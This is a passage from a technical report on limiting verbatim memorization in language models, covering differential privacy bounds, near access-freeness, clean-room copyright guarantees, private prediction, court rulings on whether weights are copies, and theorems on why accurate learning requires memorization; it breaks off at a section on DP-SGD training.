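| A yes-or-no fact, even odds | 50% | 93% | over 99.99% |

The highest limits come from applying the definition to the attacker's chance of failure, which gives p₁ ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p₀ − δ).

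Raising ε from 2 to 10 hardly changes the limit for the long passage but removes almost all protection for a four-digit code. Many secrets are also easier to guess than they look. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, in which an attacker may care only about four digits on the license plate. Recovering the whole image would be very hard, but there are only 10,000 possibilities for the digits. In text, an attacker who knows a patient's name and hospital may need to guess only the diagnosis.

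Under a rule given by Che and colleagues, when δ = 0, a safe secret's unpredictability in bits must be at least 1.44ε + log₂(m/τ), where m is the number of guesses and τ is the highest acceptable chance of success. At ε = 2, with one guess and τ set to one in a million, this is about 23 bits. A random six-digit number has about 20 bits, which is too few, but a random ten-digit number has 33. Allowing 1,000 guesses adds 10 bits to the requirement, which the ten-digit number then only just meets.

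These limits are worst cases over every procedure with the same ε and δ, and a particular procedure can be much more private. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the generic formula gives no useful limit. Using the whole curve of ε and δ pairs, the paper shows that the release raises an attacker's chance of a correct inference by less than 0.001 percentage points. At the level of prior knowledge where the release could help an attacker most, however, the possible gain is still 52 points, compared with over 99 under the standard analysis. The method also applies to DP-SGD, though these figures are for census statistics, not a language model.

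Researchers also disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. *Attaxonomy* (2024) argues that assuming the attacker knows every record but one is often far too strong for choosing ε in practice, and extends reconstruction robustness to attackers who know less. Assuming a weaker attacker seems reasonable for setting the noise in a particular release, but it is less reassuring for web text, where much of the training data is public and an attacker may know a good deal about the person in question.

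The guarantee weakens when a secret is repeated in the training data. With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the generic bound keeps the chance of extracting a random 16-digit number below one in a million for up to five copies. At ε = 10 and the same δ, the bound exceeds one in a million with only two copies.

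## Guarantees designed for copyright

Differential privacy limits everything that one unit of data adds to a model, including facts and ideas. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that limit only copying, hoping these would reduce a model's usefulness less. The best known is near access-freeness (NAF), which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*.

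### Near access-freeness

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. NAF asks what a model without access would have done. For each protected work C, the developer names a "safe" model that trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every possible output y,

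p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Adding this bound up over all outputs that closely resemble C shows that p produces such an output at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does. Each extra bit of k doubles the limit. If the safe model would copy a passage once in 10¹⁵ tries, a model with k = 10 copies it at most about once in 10¹².

The inequality looks like the one for differential privacy, but DP compares two training runs and limits what can be learned from the weights, while NAF compares the outputs of finished models, one prompt at a time. NAF therefore requires no added noise in training, and the weights may contain the whole text. Vyas and colleagues say their method does not try to prevent someone from reconstructing the training data from the weights. NAF also does not stop a user from pasting a poem into the prompt and asking the model to print it, since the safe model would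 print it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting the poem into a word processor.

### A worked example with two models

To build such a model, a developer splits the data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. Whichever work we ask about, one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, then divides by their sum Z so that the results add up to 1:

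p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x).

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which only q₁ has seen a certain sentence and there are just two other possible replies:

| Reply | q₁ (saw the sentence) | q₂ (did not) | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memorized sentence | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Another reply | 6% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| A third reply | 4% | 40% | 4% | 40% |

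The smaller values add up to about 10%, so dividing by Z multiplies each of them by ten. The combined model produces the sentence once in 100,000 tries, ten times as often as q₂ and 1/90,000 as often as q₁. Here k is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In general, k for a given prompt is at most −log₂ Z(x), so the guarantee is strong when the two models mostly agree.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that uses the geometric mean, √(q₁q₂), instead of the smaller value. It limits the average gap from the safe model rather than the largest gap. In the example, it would produce the memorized sentence 0.3% of the time, about 300 times as often as the version that uses the smaller value.

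A language model can't compare the probabilities of every possible reply, so in their text experiment Vyas and colleagues combined the models one token at a time. This can give much weaker protection than combining them over whole replies. Suppose q₁ has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each correct token 99%, while q₂ gives each one 50%. The smaller value for the correct token is 50%, and all other tokens together get at most 1%, so the combined model gives the correct token at least 98%. Over 50 tokens it reproduces the passage at least 37% of the time, while q₁ alone does so 61% of the time and q₂ about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Each token uses up almost one bit of k, and after 50 tokens hardly any protection is left.

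### Quality and compute

Vyas and colleagues tested the method on models of 125 and 350 million weights, each trained on a separate part of the C4 web collection. Combining two models lowered the loss from 3.20 to 3.16 at the larger size and from 3.87 to 3.78 at the smaller size. The gain probably comes from averaging two models. The experiment includes no model trained on both parts of the data, so it doesn't measure how much performance a developer loses by splitting the data.

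k per token averaged about 7% of the model's uncertainty about the next token at the larger size and 13% at the smaller size. If these averages held everywhere, the chance of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length, but they come from ordinary text, and k is likely to be highest inside memorized passages, where the two models disagree most.

Training two models on half the data each takes about as much compute as training one on all of it, but the provider then has to run both for every token. Another version, CP-k, also trains a third model on all the data. It draws a complete answer from that model, and rejects it and tries again if the answer is more than 2^k times as likely as under either safe model. If half of all answers pass, it needs two attempts on average, and the bound loosens from k to k + 1 bits. In a test with small images, researchers repeated two pictures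 until they made up 2% of the data. Neither picture appeared in 2,000 accepted samples, and the method rejected only 3.5% of the model's output. However, the threshold was 500 bits, which would be far too loose for a short passage of text.

The construction requires more models when works are repeated in the training data. If a work may appear in up to m training items, the developer needs m + 1 parts to be sure that one of them lacks it. A poem with 100 scattered copies could require 101 models, each trained on about 1% of the data. A developer who could find all the copies could put them in the same half instead, but deduplication misses many altered copies.

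*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which tries to combine the models better than earlier methods did by adjusting each model's weight as the output grows. Its successor, *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), reports that CP-Fuse cut exact copying more than 25-fold compared with models that had overfitted the protected text. The original token-by-token method copied segments four to seven times longer than CP-Fuse did. Both papers assume that the developer can divide the protected works cleanly between the two models.

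*Anchored Decoding* (2026) drops the split. It pairs a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text with a stronger model trained on everything, and it limits the total divergence over the whole output, so k does not accumulate token by token. The method still depends on the safe model being safe, and licensed text can contain unlicensed quotations that the model may copy.

### Two ways to leak under the definition

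*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves with two constructions that a model can satisfy NAF and still reveal its training data word for word.

One example uses a prompt that contains only a work's ideas. A training procedure could build an ordinary model along with a lookup table that files every training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about getting through life returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Suppose two such models are trained on separate parts of the data and then combined. The model trained on the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other text 0. The other model gives the book some tiny probability, say 10⁻¹⁵. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁵ for the book and 0 for every other text, so dividing by Z raises the book's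 probability to 1. The theorem still holds because it lets k depend on the prompt, and k is about 50 bits for this one.

The other construction keeps k small for every prompt but relies on many queries. The safe model answers every prompt with a 0 or 1, each equally likely. The real model treats the prompt as a position in the training data, stored as a string of bits, and returns the bit at that position slightly more than half the time. With k = 0.1, it returns the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost always get the right bit. A 250-character passage has 2,000 bits, so ten million queries recover it, even though each answer departs from the safe model by at most a tenth of a bit.

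No developer trains a language model like this. The two proofs show a gap in the definition, which doesn't limit what a user can learn from a series of answers, but they don't show that ordinary models leak this way. Cohen himself thinks NAF may protect well in many natural settings.

There is some evidence of a practical weakness, though it comes from image generators. Cohen discusses an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi prompted a protected model with the caption of a training image. A single attempt produced an infringing picture 0.4% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.6%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the rates were 8.5% and 77.4%. The researchers had fine-tuned the model repeatedly on the target image, and their version of CP-k accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original guarantee may not apply to it.

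### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement is named after clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but never shows them the original, so any resemblance must be a coincidence.

In the formal version, the clean room for a copyrighted work is a model trained on the same data with everything derived from that work removed. A user stays within β if, for every copyrighted work, their probability of copying it in that work's clean room is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every such user copies any copyrighted work with probability at most κ when using the real model. A "user" here means a person's whole way of working, including all their prompts and prior knowledge. The guarantee closes both gaps in NAF because it covers long series of queries and prompts based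 on a work's ideas.

The definition protects people who would not otherwise have copied. Someone who types in a poem and asks for it back has a high β and gets no guarantee, which seems reasonable.

Cohen then proves that differentially private training is clean, provided that the dataset is "golden": at most one training item may derive from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could hold the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. It could hold any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Removing everything that derives from one work then removes at most one item, so the DP bound for a single copy applies, and the chance of copying that work is at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works behind the data, plus β for works that the data don't contain, gives

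κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

When δ is negligible, the risk is about e^ε times β times N. Cohen illustrates this with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. A best-selling novelist might accept a copying risk of one in a billion, and someone writing a wedding toast one in ten. The paper prints the β that each writer would need, but its figures don't follow from the formula. With δ = 0, e⁵ is about 148, and 148 × 200,000 is about 30 million, which gives these values:

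| Writer | Accepted risk κ | β printed in the paper | β from the theorem | β with only 20,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Toast writer | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The true requirements are about 30 and 300 times stricter than the printed ones. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The toast writer would need a β near the strict end of that range, and the novelist would need one far outside it. With VaultGemma's δ and 200,000 works, the δ term alone comes to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, so no amount of care by the novelist would bring the risk down to one in a billion.

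The factor N is probably much too pessimistic. It treats every work in the data as equally likely to be copied, but as Cohen points out, a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 100 works had ideas close enough to the toast, a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough for the writer.

The bigger obstacle is building the golden dataset. Cohen calls this hopeless at the scale needed to pretrain a large model, since someone would have to trace quotations, parodies and adaptations through the whole corpus. It looks feasible but expensive for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of items. An imperfect dataset still gives a guarantee for each work that meets the condition. The theorem also treats a whole work as the privacy unit, so it doesn't apply directly to a model like VaultGemma, whose training data spreads a novel over many sequences.

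Nobody, including the user, can check a user's β. Cohen's only argument that people can keep it low is that they write original things every day despite having read a great deal. He suggests a liability rule that doesn't require knowing β. The provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data.

### Guarantees for marked tokens

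Another way to preserve more of a model's usefulness under differential privacy is to protect less text. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) lets the developer write a rule that marks the sensitive tokens, such as the number in "My SSN is 123-45-6789". The guarantee then applies to pairs of datasets that differ only in the marked tokens of one record. Training alternates between ordinary updates on the unmarked text and noisy ones on the marked text.

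The selective method was tested on Wikipedia articles with every digit marked, using a very small network of an older type. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary DP-SGD and 160 with the selective method. Lower is better, and ε was close to 4.9 for both private models. Protecting only the digits still raised the loss about 60% as much as protecting everything. On simulated customer-service chats, the two private methods did about equally well.

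Selective DP limits what the weights can reveal, but only about the marked tokens. It suits phone numbers and account codes, if the marking rule finds them. It does not protect an unmarked novel, and marking the whole novel would lose most of the benefit of protecting only selected tokens.

### Guarantees on predictions

A provider that never releases its model's weights could apply the privacy guarantee only to the model's answers, an approach called private prediction. One version, PMixED, divides the private data among several models, pulls each model's prediction toward that of a public model, and averages the results. A model trained with DP can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss, but with PMixED every token uses up some of a fixed privacy budget. The longer the service runs, the closer its answers have to stay to the public model's.

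*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses PAC privacy, which sets the noise by how much the output varies with the data instead of by the worst case. The method forms 128 overlapping subsets of a private corpus, with each record in exactly 64, and trains a small add-on to GPT-2 on each subset. It picks one subset at random as the "real" one, and the guarantee limits what users can learn about which it is. For each token, all 128 versions vote, and the system adds noise to the real version's vote in proportion to the disagreement. On about 83% of tokens, the vote was unanimous and needed no noise.

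At the strictest setting, someone who had seen a million tokens could correctly tell whether a given record was in the real subset at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The system predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for public GPT-2 and 43.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. At a matched guarantee, it kept 98% of the gain available to it from private data. PMixED kept at most 56%, and only 1% to 3% over a million tokens, but the corpus was small for PMixED, which may have disadvantaged it. Running 128 versions made the service five times slower.

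But a method can hide whether a record was used and still output its content. The researchers made every version whose subset contained a canary memorize it perfectly, then prompted for it. At a moderately strict setting, the system output the canary's next token about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained it, because half of the voting versions had seen it. An observer learned nothing about the subset but still saw the token. The test covered only one token, and a 50-token passage would almost never appear if each token had only a one-in-two chance of being output. Even so, the theorem itself does not limit copying.

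### Objections from copyright law

Legal scholars doubt that any of these definitions matches the law. *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran) argues that such guarantees are both too strict and too lenient. They restrict a model's use of facts, ideas and public-domain works, which anyone may use, and they fail when a work's wording survives in quotations and adaptations elsewhere in the data. Cohen accepts both points but replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a condition meant to prevent infringement can safely be stricter than the law but must not be more lenient. His reply seems right, but it depends on the golden dataset, which avoids the second problem by assuming that the data contains no other copies of the work's wording.

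Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann say that NAF gets the law wrong, because someone who copies a work from the plaintiff can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that a small k won't excuse anyone if a model outputs a passage it trained on. NAF does lower the chance of such output.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Much memorized text is factual or generic, and copyright protects it weakly or not at all. A model can also infringe without copying any passage, by reproducing a novel's characters and world in new words, and a bound on verbatim copying does not address this.

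Haviv and colleagues also deny that extraction proves that a model contains a copy, because the attacker supplies prompts and prior knowledge. They compare extraction to using a brain scan to reconstruct what someone saw. Lemley and Cooper answer that a brain scan needs a separate system to draw the picture, while a language model generates the memorized text itself, and the prompt affects only whether the text comes out. The controls in the book experiments support Lemley and Cooper, since the same prompts recovered almost nothing from books the models had never seen. Haviv and colleagues have a stronger case on the separate question of whether such stored information is legally a copy. They would judge a model by its outputs, and suggest asking whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. NAF and clean-room protection are based on the same comparison.

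### Whether the weights are a copy

Courts disagree about whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German society that collects musicians' royalties, a Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court found that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

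The Munich court reached the same conclusion in July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works inexactly, and treated memorization in the model as an infringement separate from the outputs. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. Both German rulings come from a regional court, so a higher court could still overturn them.

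When Lemley and Cooper wrote, US courts had not addressed whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. The US Copyright Office has taken the broader view that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case for this. If the weights contain a copy, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the work, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

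Under the Munich approach, guarantees that cover only outputs give a provider little help. The two-model construction, PMixED and PAC-private generation all allow the weights to contain the text. Differentially private training limits what anyone can recover from the weights, and selective DP does so for marked tokens. Such a limit would also be useful evidence under a functional test, but only for works with few copies in the data.

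## Proofs that accurate learning needs some memorization

A differential privacy guarantee limits how much a model can retain about any one unit of data. Other theorems prove that, for certain kinds of data, every learner with near-optimal accuracy must retain a good deal about individual training examples. If this requirement extended to whole passages of ordinary text, no training procedure could bound verbatim copying without making the model worse. The theorems don't establish that, although one of them comes fairly close.

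### Examples that appear only once

Most photographs labeled "bird" show common species in common poses, but a large collection also contains many unusual ones, such as a kiwi seen from behind. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models such data as a large number of groups of similar examples with the same label. The distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few groups are common and a great many are rare. In a training set drawn from it, many groups have exactly one example.

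When a group appears once, a learner can either fit that example, accepting a label that nothing else in the data supports, or ignore it. Fitting it means memorizing the label, which Feldman defines by comparing training with and without the example. For a training procedure A, a training set S and an example x_i with label y_i, the memorization score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S gives x_i the label y_i] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i does so].

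If models get the label right 95% of the time after training on the example and 15% of the time otherwise, the score is the difference, 0.8. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. A label that the model could have predicted from other examples scores close to zero. In a language model, the example is the text so far and the label is the next token.

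The argument that a good learner has to memorize such labels goes as follows:

1. The learner doesn't know how common each group is. It only sees the sample.
2. If a group appears once in the sample, its expected share of future data is a number τ₁, which depends on the sample size n and on how group frequencies are distributed.
3. If the learner can't infer the group's label from other groups, the one example is its only evidence. A model that gets this example wrong will probably get the whole group wrong, at an expected cost of τ₁.
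4. These costs add up over all the examples that the model fails to fit.

The expected error is therefore at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong, plus similar terms for groups that appear two or more times. τ₁ is the weighted average of the frequency α over all groups, where each group's weight is α(1 − α)^(n−1), which is proportional to its chance of appearing exactly once.

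One of Feldman's examples has only two kinds of group. The table fills it in for 1,000 training examples.

| Kind of group | Number of groups | Frequency of each | Groups that appear exactly once | Share of future data from those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Very rare | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

Suppose there are two equally likely labels. A learner that fits every example will be wrong about 34.2% of the time, because much of the future data comes from groups it has never seen. A learner that guesses on the 684 groups it saw once will be wrong about 43.4% of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from the 184 uncommon groups. If the learner could recognize the 500 very rare groups, ignoring them would raise its error by about 0.025 percentage points. But it can't tell from a single example whether a group is uncommon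 or very rare, so it has to memorize all 684 labels to get the benefit of memorizing the 184 uncommon ones.

The loss is also substantial for a more natural distribution, Zipf's, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten labels, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. Not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to a best achievable error of 15%. The result depends on many groups having a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If every group is either much more common or much rarer than that, Feldman proves that ignoring examples seen only once adds almost no error.

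Some direct evidence supports the theory, though it comes from images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later estimated memorization scores for standard image datasets and found that models trained without the memorized examples were significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's accuracy on the test image depended on training on the other.

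The inequality by which differential privacy limits copying also limits label memorization. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that hasn't seen an example guesses its label correctly 10% of the time. At an ε of about 1.8, e^ε is about 6, so a private learner gets at most about 60% of once-seen labels right. For 5,000 groups with a Zipf distribution, Feldman calculates that this limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If a population contains one subgroup of each kind, the same privacy adds more than twice as much error for the subgroup with fewer examples.

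### When a learner must keep the whole example

A label is a small thing to memorize. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that on some tasks a near-optimal learner must retain almost everything about the examples it sees only once. One task is a simplified version of language modeling:

- Each group has a hidden reference string of d random bits.
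- A training example contains the group's name, the opening of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors may flip some of the bits.
- In the test, the learner gets another opening of random length from the same string and has to predict the next bit.

Suppose there is one training example for the group. If the test opening is shorter than the training opening, the answer is a bit that the learner has already seen. Otherwise it has to guess, so even the best learner is wrong about 25% of the time. But the test can stop at any point in the string, so the learner can't decide in advance which bits to drop. In the version without random errors, a learner whose error is e above the best possible must retain at least

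(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2e))

bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and (d + 1)/2 is the average number of bits in the example. With d = 999, the average example has 500 bits. A learner within one percentage point of the best error has to retain at least 429 of them, and one within five points at least 266.

If n training examples are drawn from n equally common groups, about 37% of them are the only example from their group, so the total information the learner must retain grows in proportion to n times d. Some of this information is useless. If random errors flipped 5% of the bits, about 29% of the information in a perfectly retained example would describe the errors in that copy, because the learner can't distinguish flipped bits from correct ones. A language model in the same position would have to store a document's typos along with its text.

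Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for a sorting task in which each example has d yes-or-no features. A few features are fixed within each group and the rest are random, so a learner with a single example can't tell which ones are fixed. To check whether an attacker could recover the stored features, they trained simple classifiers on 500 examples with 1,000 features each, of which about 170 mattered. An attacker who could only query the model recovered every feature of the once-seen examples from one kind of classifier and about 98% of them from a small neural network. In one run, the attack could recover almost 90% of the features while the network still misclassified nearly all new examples from the same groups.

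These proofs have demanding assumptions. The groups must be independent, so data about one doesn't help with another. Many groups must appear only once at the given sample size, and the guarantee weakens as the sample grows. The learner must also be close to the best possible accuracy. The bits measure information in the model, which may not be extractable as text, although extraction was easy in the experiment.

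Brown and colleagues show that a differentially private learner with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, trained on independent draws from a fixed distribution, retains fewer than six bits of excess information per example on average. On their tasks, this is too little, so the learner must fall well short of the best accuracy.

### More data lowers the floor

Both of these results are about groups with very few examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) works out how much memorization is still necessary as the number of examples from a group grows. The learner must tell whether a new point with d coordinates belongs to a certain cluster or to a background distribution. The paper measures excess memorization, the information the model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the cluster itself.

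Their proof relies on a new point from the cluster being only weakly related to the training examples, so at most a small fraction ρ of the model's information about those examples applies to the new point. An accurate prediction needs a roughly fixed amount of information about the new point, so the model must hold at least about 1/ρ times that amount about its training data. They calculate ρ for several kinds of cluster and subtract what the model has legitimately learned about the cluster.

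For Gaussian clusters, the excess is at least about d/n bits in total for n examples. For the sorting task from Brown and colleagues, it is about d/4ⁿ. The table shows both for d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian cluster | Sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 2 | 2,048 bits | 256 bits |
| 4 | 1,024 bits | 16 bits |
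| 6 | 683 bits | 1 bit |

Simple learning methods memorize roughly these amounts, so the bounds are close to exact. The figures are totals, so in the Gaussian case the average excess per example falls faster, as d/n². Feldman and colleagues conclude that for Gaussian clusters, more data is the only way to memorize less at the same accuracy.

The extra data has to be independent, though. Fifty different reports of one event reduce the minimum a model must memorize to be accurate, but repeated copies of the same report add no information about the event and, as the *Hubble* experiments found, make a model more likely to memorize the wording. Deduplicating and then collecting more independent text on rare subjects reduces both the need to memorize and the tendency to do so.

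Feldman and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to language models because a language model is also a classifier, which assigns each context a next token. Models represent similar contexts as nearby vectors, and many clusters of contexts are rare. The analogy is reasonable, but the bits in the theorem describe the coordinates of a vector. A model could retain many of those bits and still be unable to reproduce the sentence that the vector came from.

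### Generating text privately

Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced *language generation in the limit*, a theoretical model of producing text rather than classifying examples. A "language" is a set of valid strings. An adversary picks one language from a list that the learner knows and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the learner must output another from the same language that has not yet been revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its outputs are always valid and new. Repeating a training string counts as a failure, so the definition rules out copying a whole string verbatim.

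Without privacy, this is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it remains possible under differential privacy for any ε above zero, even when the guarantee covers the learner's entire stream of outputs. However, privacy can require far more data. For some lists of k languages, a non-private learner needs one string before it can always answer correctly, whichever language the adversary picked, while a private learner needs on the order of k/ε. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 strings.

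Identifying which language the training strings come from is harder than generating new strings from it. Suppose the list of candidate languages contains the even numbers and all whole numbers. An ordinary learner can guess "even numbers" until an odd one appears. A private learner can't let a single string change its guess that much, and Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no private learner can always settle on the right language when one language contains the other and both are infinite. A private learner could still generate easily by producing only even numbers, which belong to both languages.

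Privacy hinders learning less when the strings are drawn at random from a fixed distribution than when an adversary chooses them. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly the error shrinks as the number of samples n grows. For identification, the error shrinks essentially as fast with privacy as without it at any fixed ε. For generation, the effect of privacy depends on what the learner knows in advance. If the learner has a public "witness bound", which is roughly a limit on how far it must look for strings that rule out a wrong language, the error still shrinks exponentially. A pure guarantee (δ = 0) then multiplies the exponent by about ε when ε is below 1, and reduces it by at most a constant factor when ε is larger.

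Suppose a learner's decision depends on seeing a string that makes up 1% of the data. In 1,000 samples the string appears about ten times, and the chance of missing it is about e^−10, or one in 22,000. Hiding the string would take changes to about ten samples, so a private learner with privacy parameter ε fails with a probability of about e^(−10ε). At ε = 0.5 that is 0.7%, and the learner needs twice as much data to get back to one in 22,000.

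Without a witness bound, the learner has to decide which strings are absent, and for some pairs of languages no learner with a pure guarantee (δ = 0) can achieve an exponential rate. Allowing a nonzero δ restores that rate if and only if log(1/δ) grows more slowly than n. A δ of 1/n² easily meets this condition, so the impossibility matters little for the usual guarantees.

Both studies use settings very different from training a neural network on web text. Their learners know the list of candidate languages in advance and have unlimited computation. Strings are judged only as valid or invalid, not by quality or likelihood, so a learner that only ever produced one dull kind of sentence would pass. The k/ε figure can't be applied to a real model because nobody can say what k would be for a network with a billion weights. The results do suggest that a private learner can still produce new,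 well-formed text, which fits the common view that privacy makes a model lose knowledge before it loses grammar. Training runs are needed to measure how much knowledge private models lose in practice.

### From bits and labels to whole passages

The best argument that accurate language models must memorize some text verbatim is based on their pretraining objective, which is to predict the exact next token. If a held-out document quotes a passage that appeared once in the training data, a model that can recite the passage will have the lowest loss on the quotation. Web text is full of such passages, including quotations, software licenses, code and product numbers, and by Feldman's argument a learner can't know which will appear again. So the lowest possible loss on raw web text probably requires some verbatim memorization.

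But this memorization mostly improves accuracy at reciting. For example, deduplicating the training data removed the advantage that Lee and colleagues' models had on near-copied documents. Few users would miss that ability, apart from people who want a model to recite poems, scripture or standard legal wording. Such texts usually have so many copies that a differential privacy guarantee for single sequences doesn't prevent a model from learning them.

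Verbatim memorization would be much more valuable if models needed it to learn rare facts. The theorem's assumption of independent groups matters most here. The reference strings are random, so the learner has no way to separate content from wording. A language model is trained on millions of other documents, from which it learns that "the firm was founded in 1911" and "the company dates from 1911" mean the same thing, so it can retain the year without the sentence. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker version of their result to hold without independence, provided that the learner can't distinguish useful information from irrelevant detail. The *FictionalQA* results suggest that a language model can often distinguish facts from their wording. Text that can't be paraphrased, such as a phone number or a serial number, is an exception, because the fact and the wording are the same and no method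 can keep one without the other.

Feldman's theorem also doesn't imply copying, because a label takes far less information than a passage. A simple example shows how large the gap is. Suppose a learner in Feldman's model builds a table with one entry per group, and picks each entry at random with a probability proportional to e^(ε × count), where the count is the number of training examples with that label. Each example affects only one entry, so the table as a whole satisfies differential privacy with the chosen ε and δ = 0. If a group appears once and there are ten possible labels, the entry is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9):

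| ε | Once-seen labels the table gets right | Limit on copying a 50-token passage with p₀ = 2⁻⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 99.96% | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At ε = 10, a private learner can therefore memorize nearly every label it sees once, while the same guarantee limits its chance of reproducing an unpredictable passage to about one in 50 billion. Facts with more possible answers are harder to retain, and the learner would keep one with 22,000 equally likely answers, such as an unusual surname, about half the time. This learner is a lookup table, and a neural network trained with noisy gradients may learn much less than its guarantee permits. The example shows only that a learner can learn from single examples without being able to reproduce passages.

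Developers can sometimes get around Feldman's theorem, which assumes that the learner can't tell useful rare examples from useless ones, by removing useless ones before training. For example, a filter can remove phone numbers in email signatures, which are unlikely to help with anything. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, that current theory treats valid but unusual examples and plain errors alike, although a developer would want to keep the former and suppress the latter. Separating them at the scale of web text is hard, though, because a surprising fact and a mistake often look the same when each appears once.

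Researchers could connect the theorems to text by adapting Feldman and Zhang's test. They would train many small language models on random subsets of the same corpus and estimate, for each training document, which held-out documents the models predict worse without it. Then they would check whether those held-out documents share long runs of wording with that training document or only its facts. If nearly all of them share wording, memorizing rare documents mostly helps models recite text, and a bound on copying should do little harm to their other abilities.

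If many share only facts, researchers could next plant invented facts, each stated in a single document, and train ordinary and private models at several values of ε. They could then compare how many questions about the facts each model answers with how many of the documents it completes in the prefix test. If a private model still answered the questions but no longer completed the documents, that would be strong evidence that the memorization needed for accuracy is less than verbatim copying. They would have to repeat the test at several model sizes, because Huang and colleagues found that larger models retain more rare material.

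## Training with differential privacy and its measured cost

VaultGemma is the largest language model trained with differential privacy with public results. It recalls facts much worse than an ordinary model of its size, although Google trained it on about 27 times as many tokens. Both its privacy guarantee and much of its shortfall in recall come from the training method, DP-SGD, which changes each gradient step in a few places.

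### A single training step
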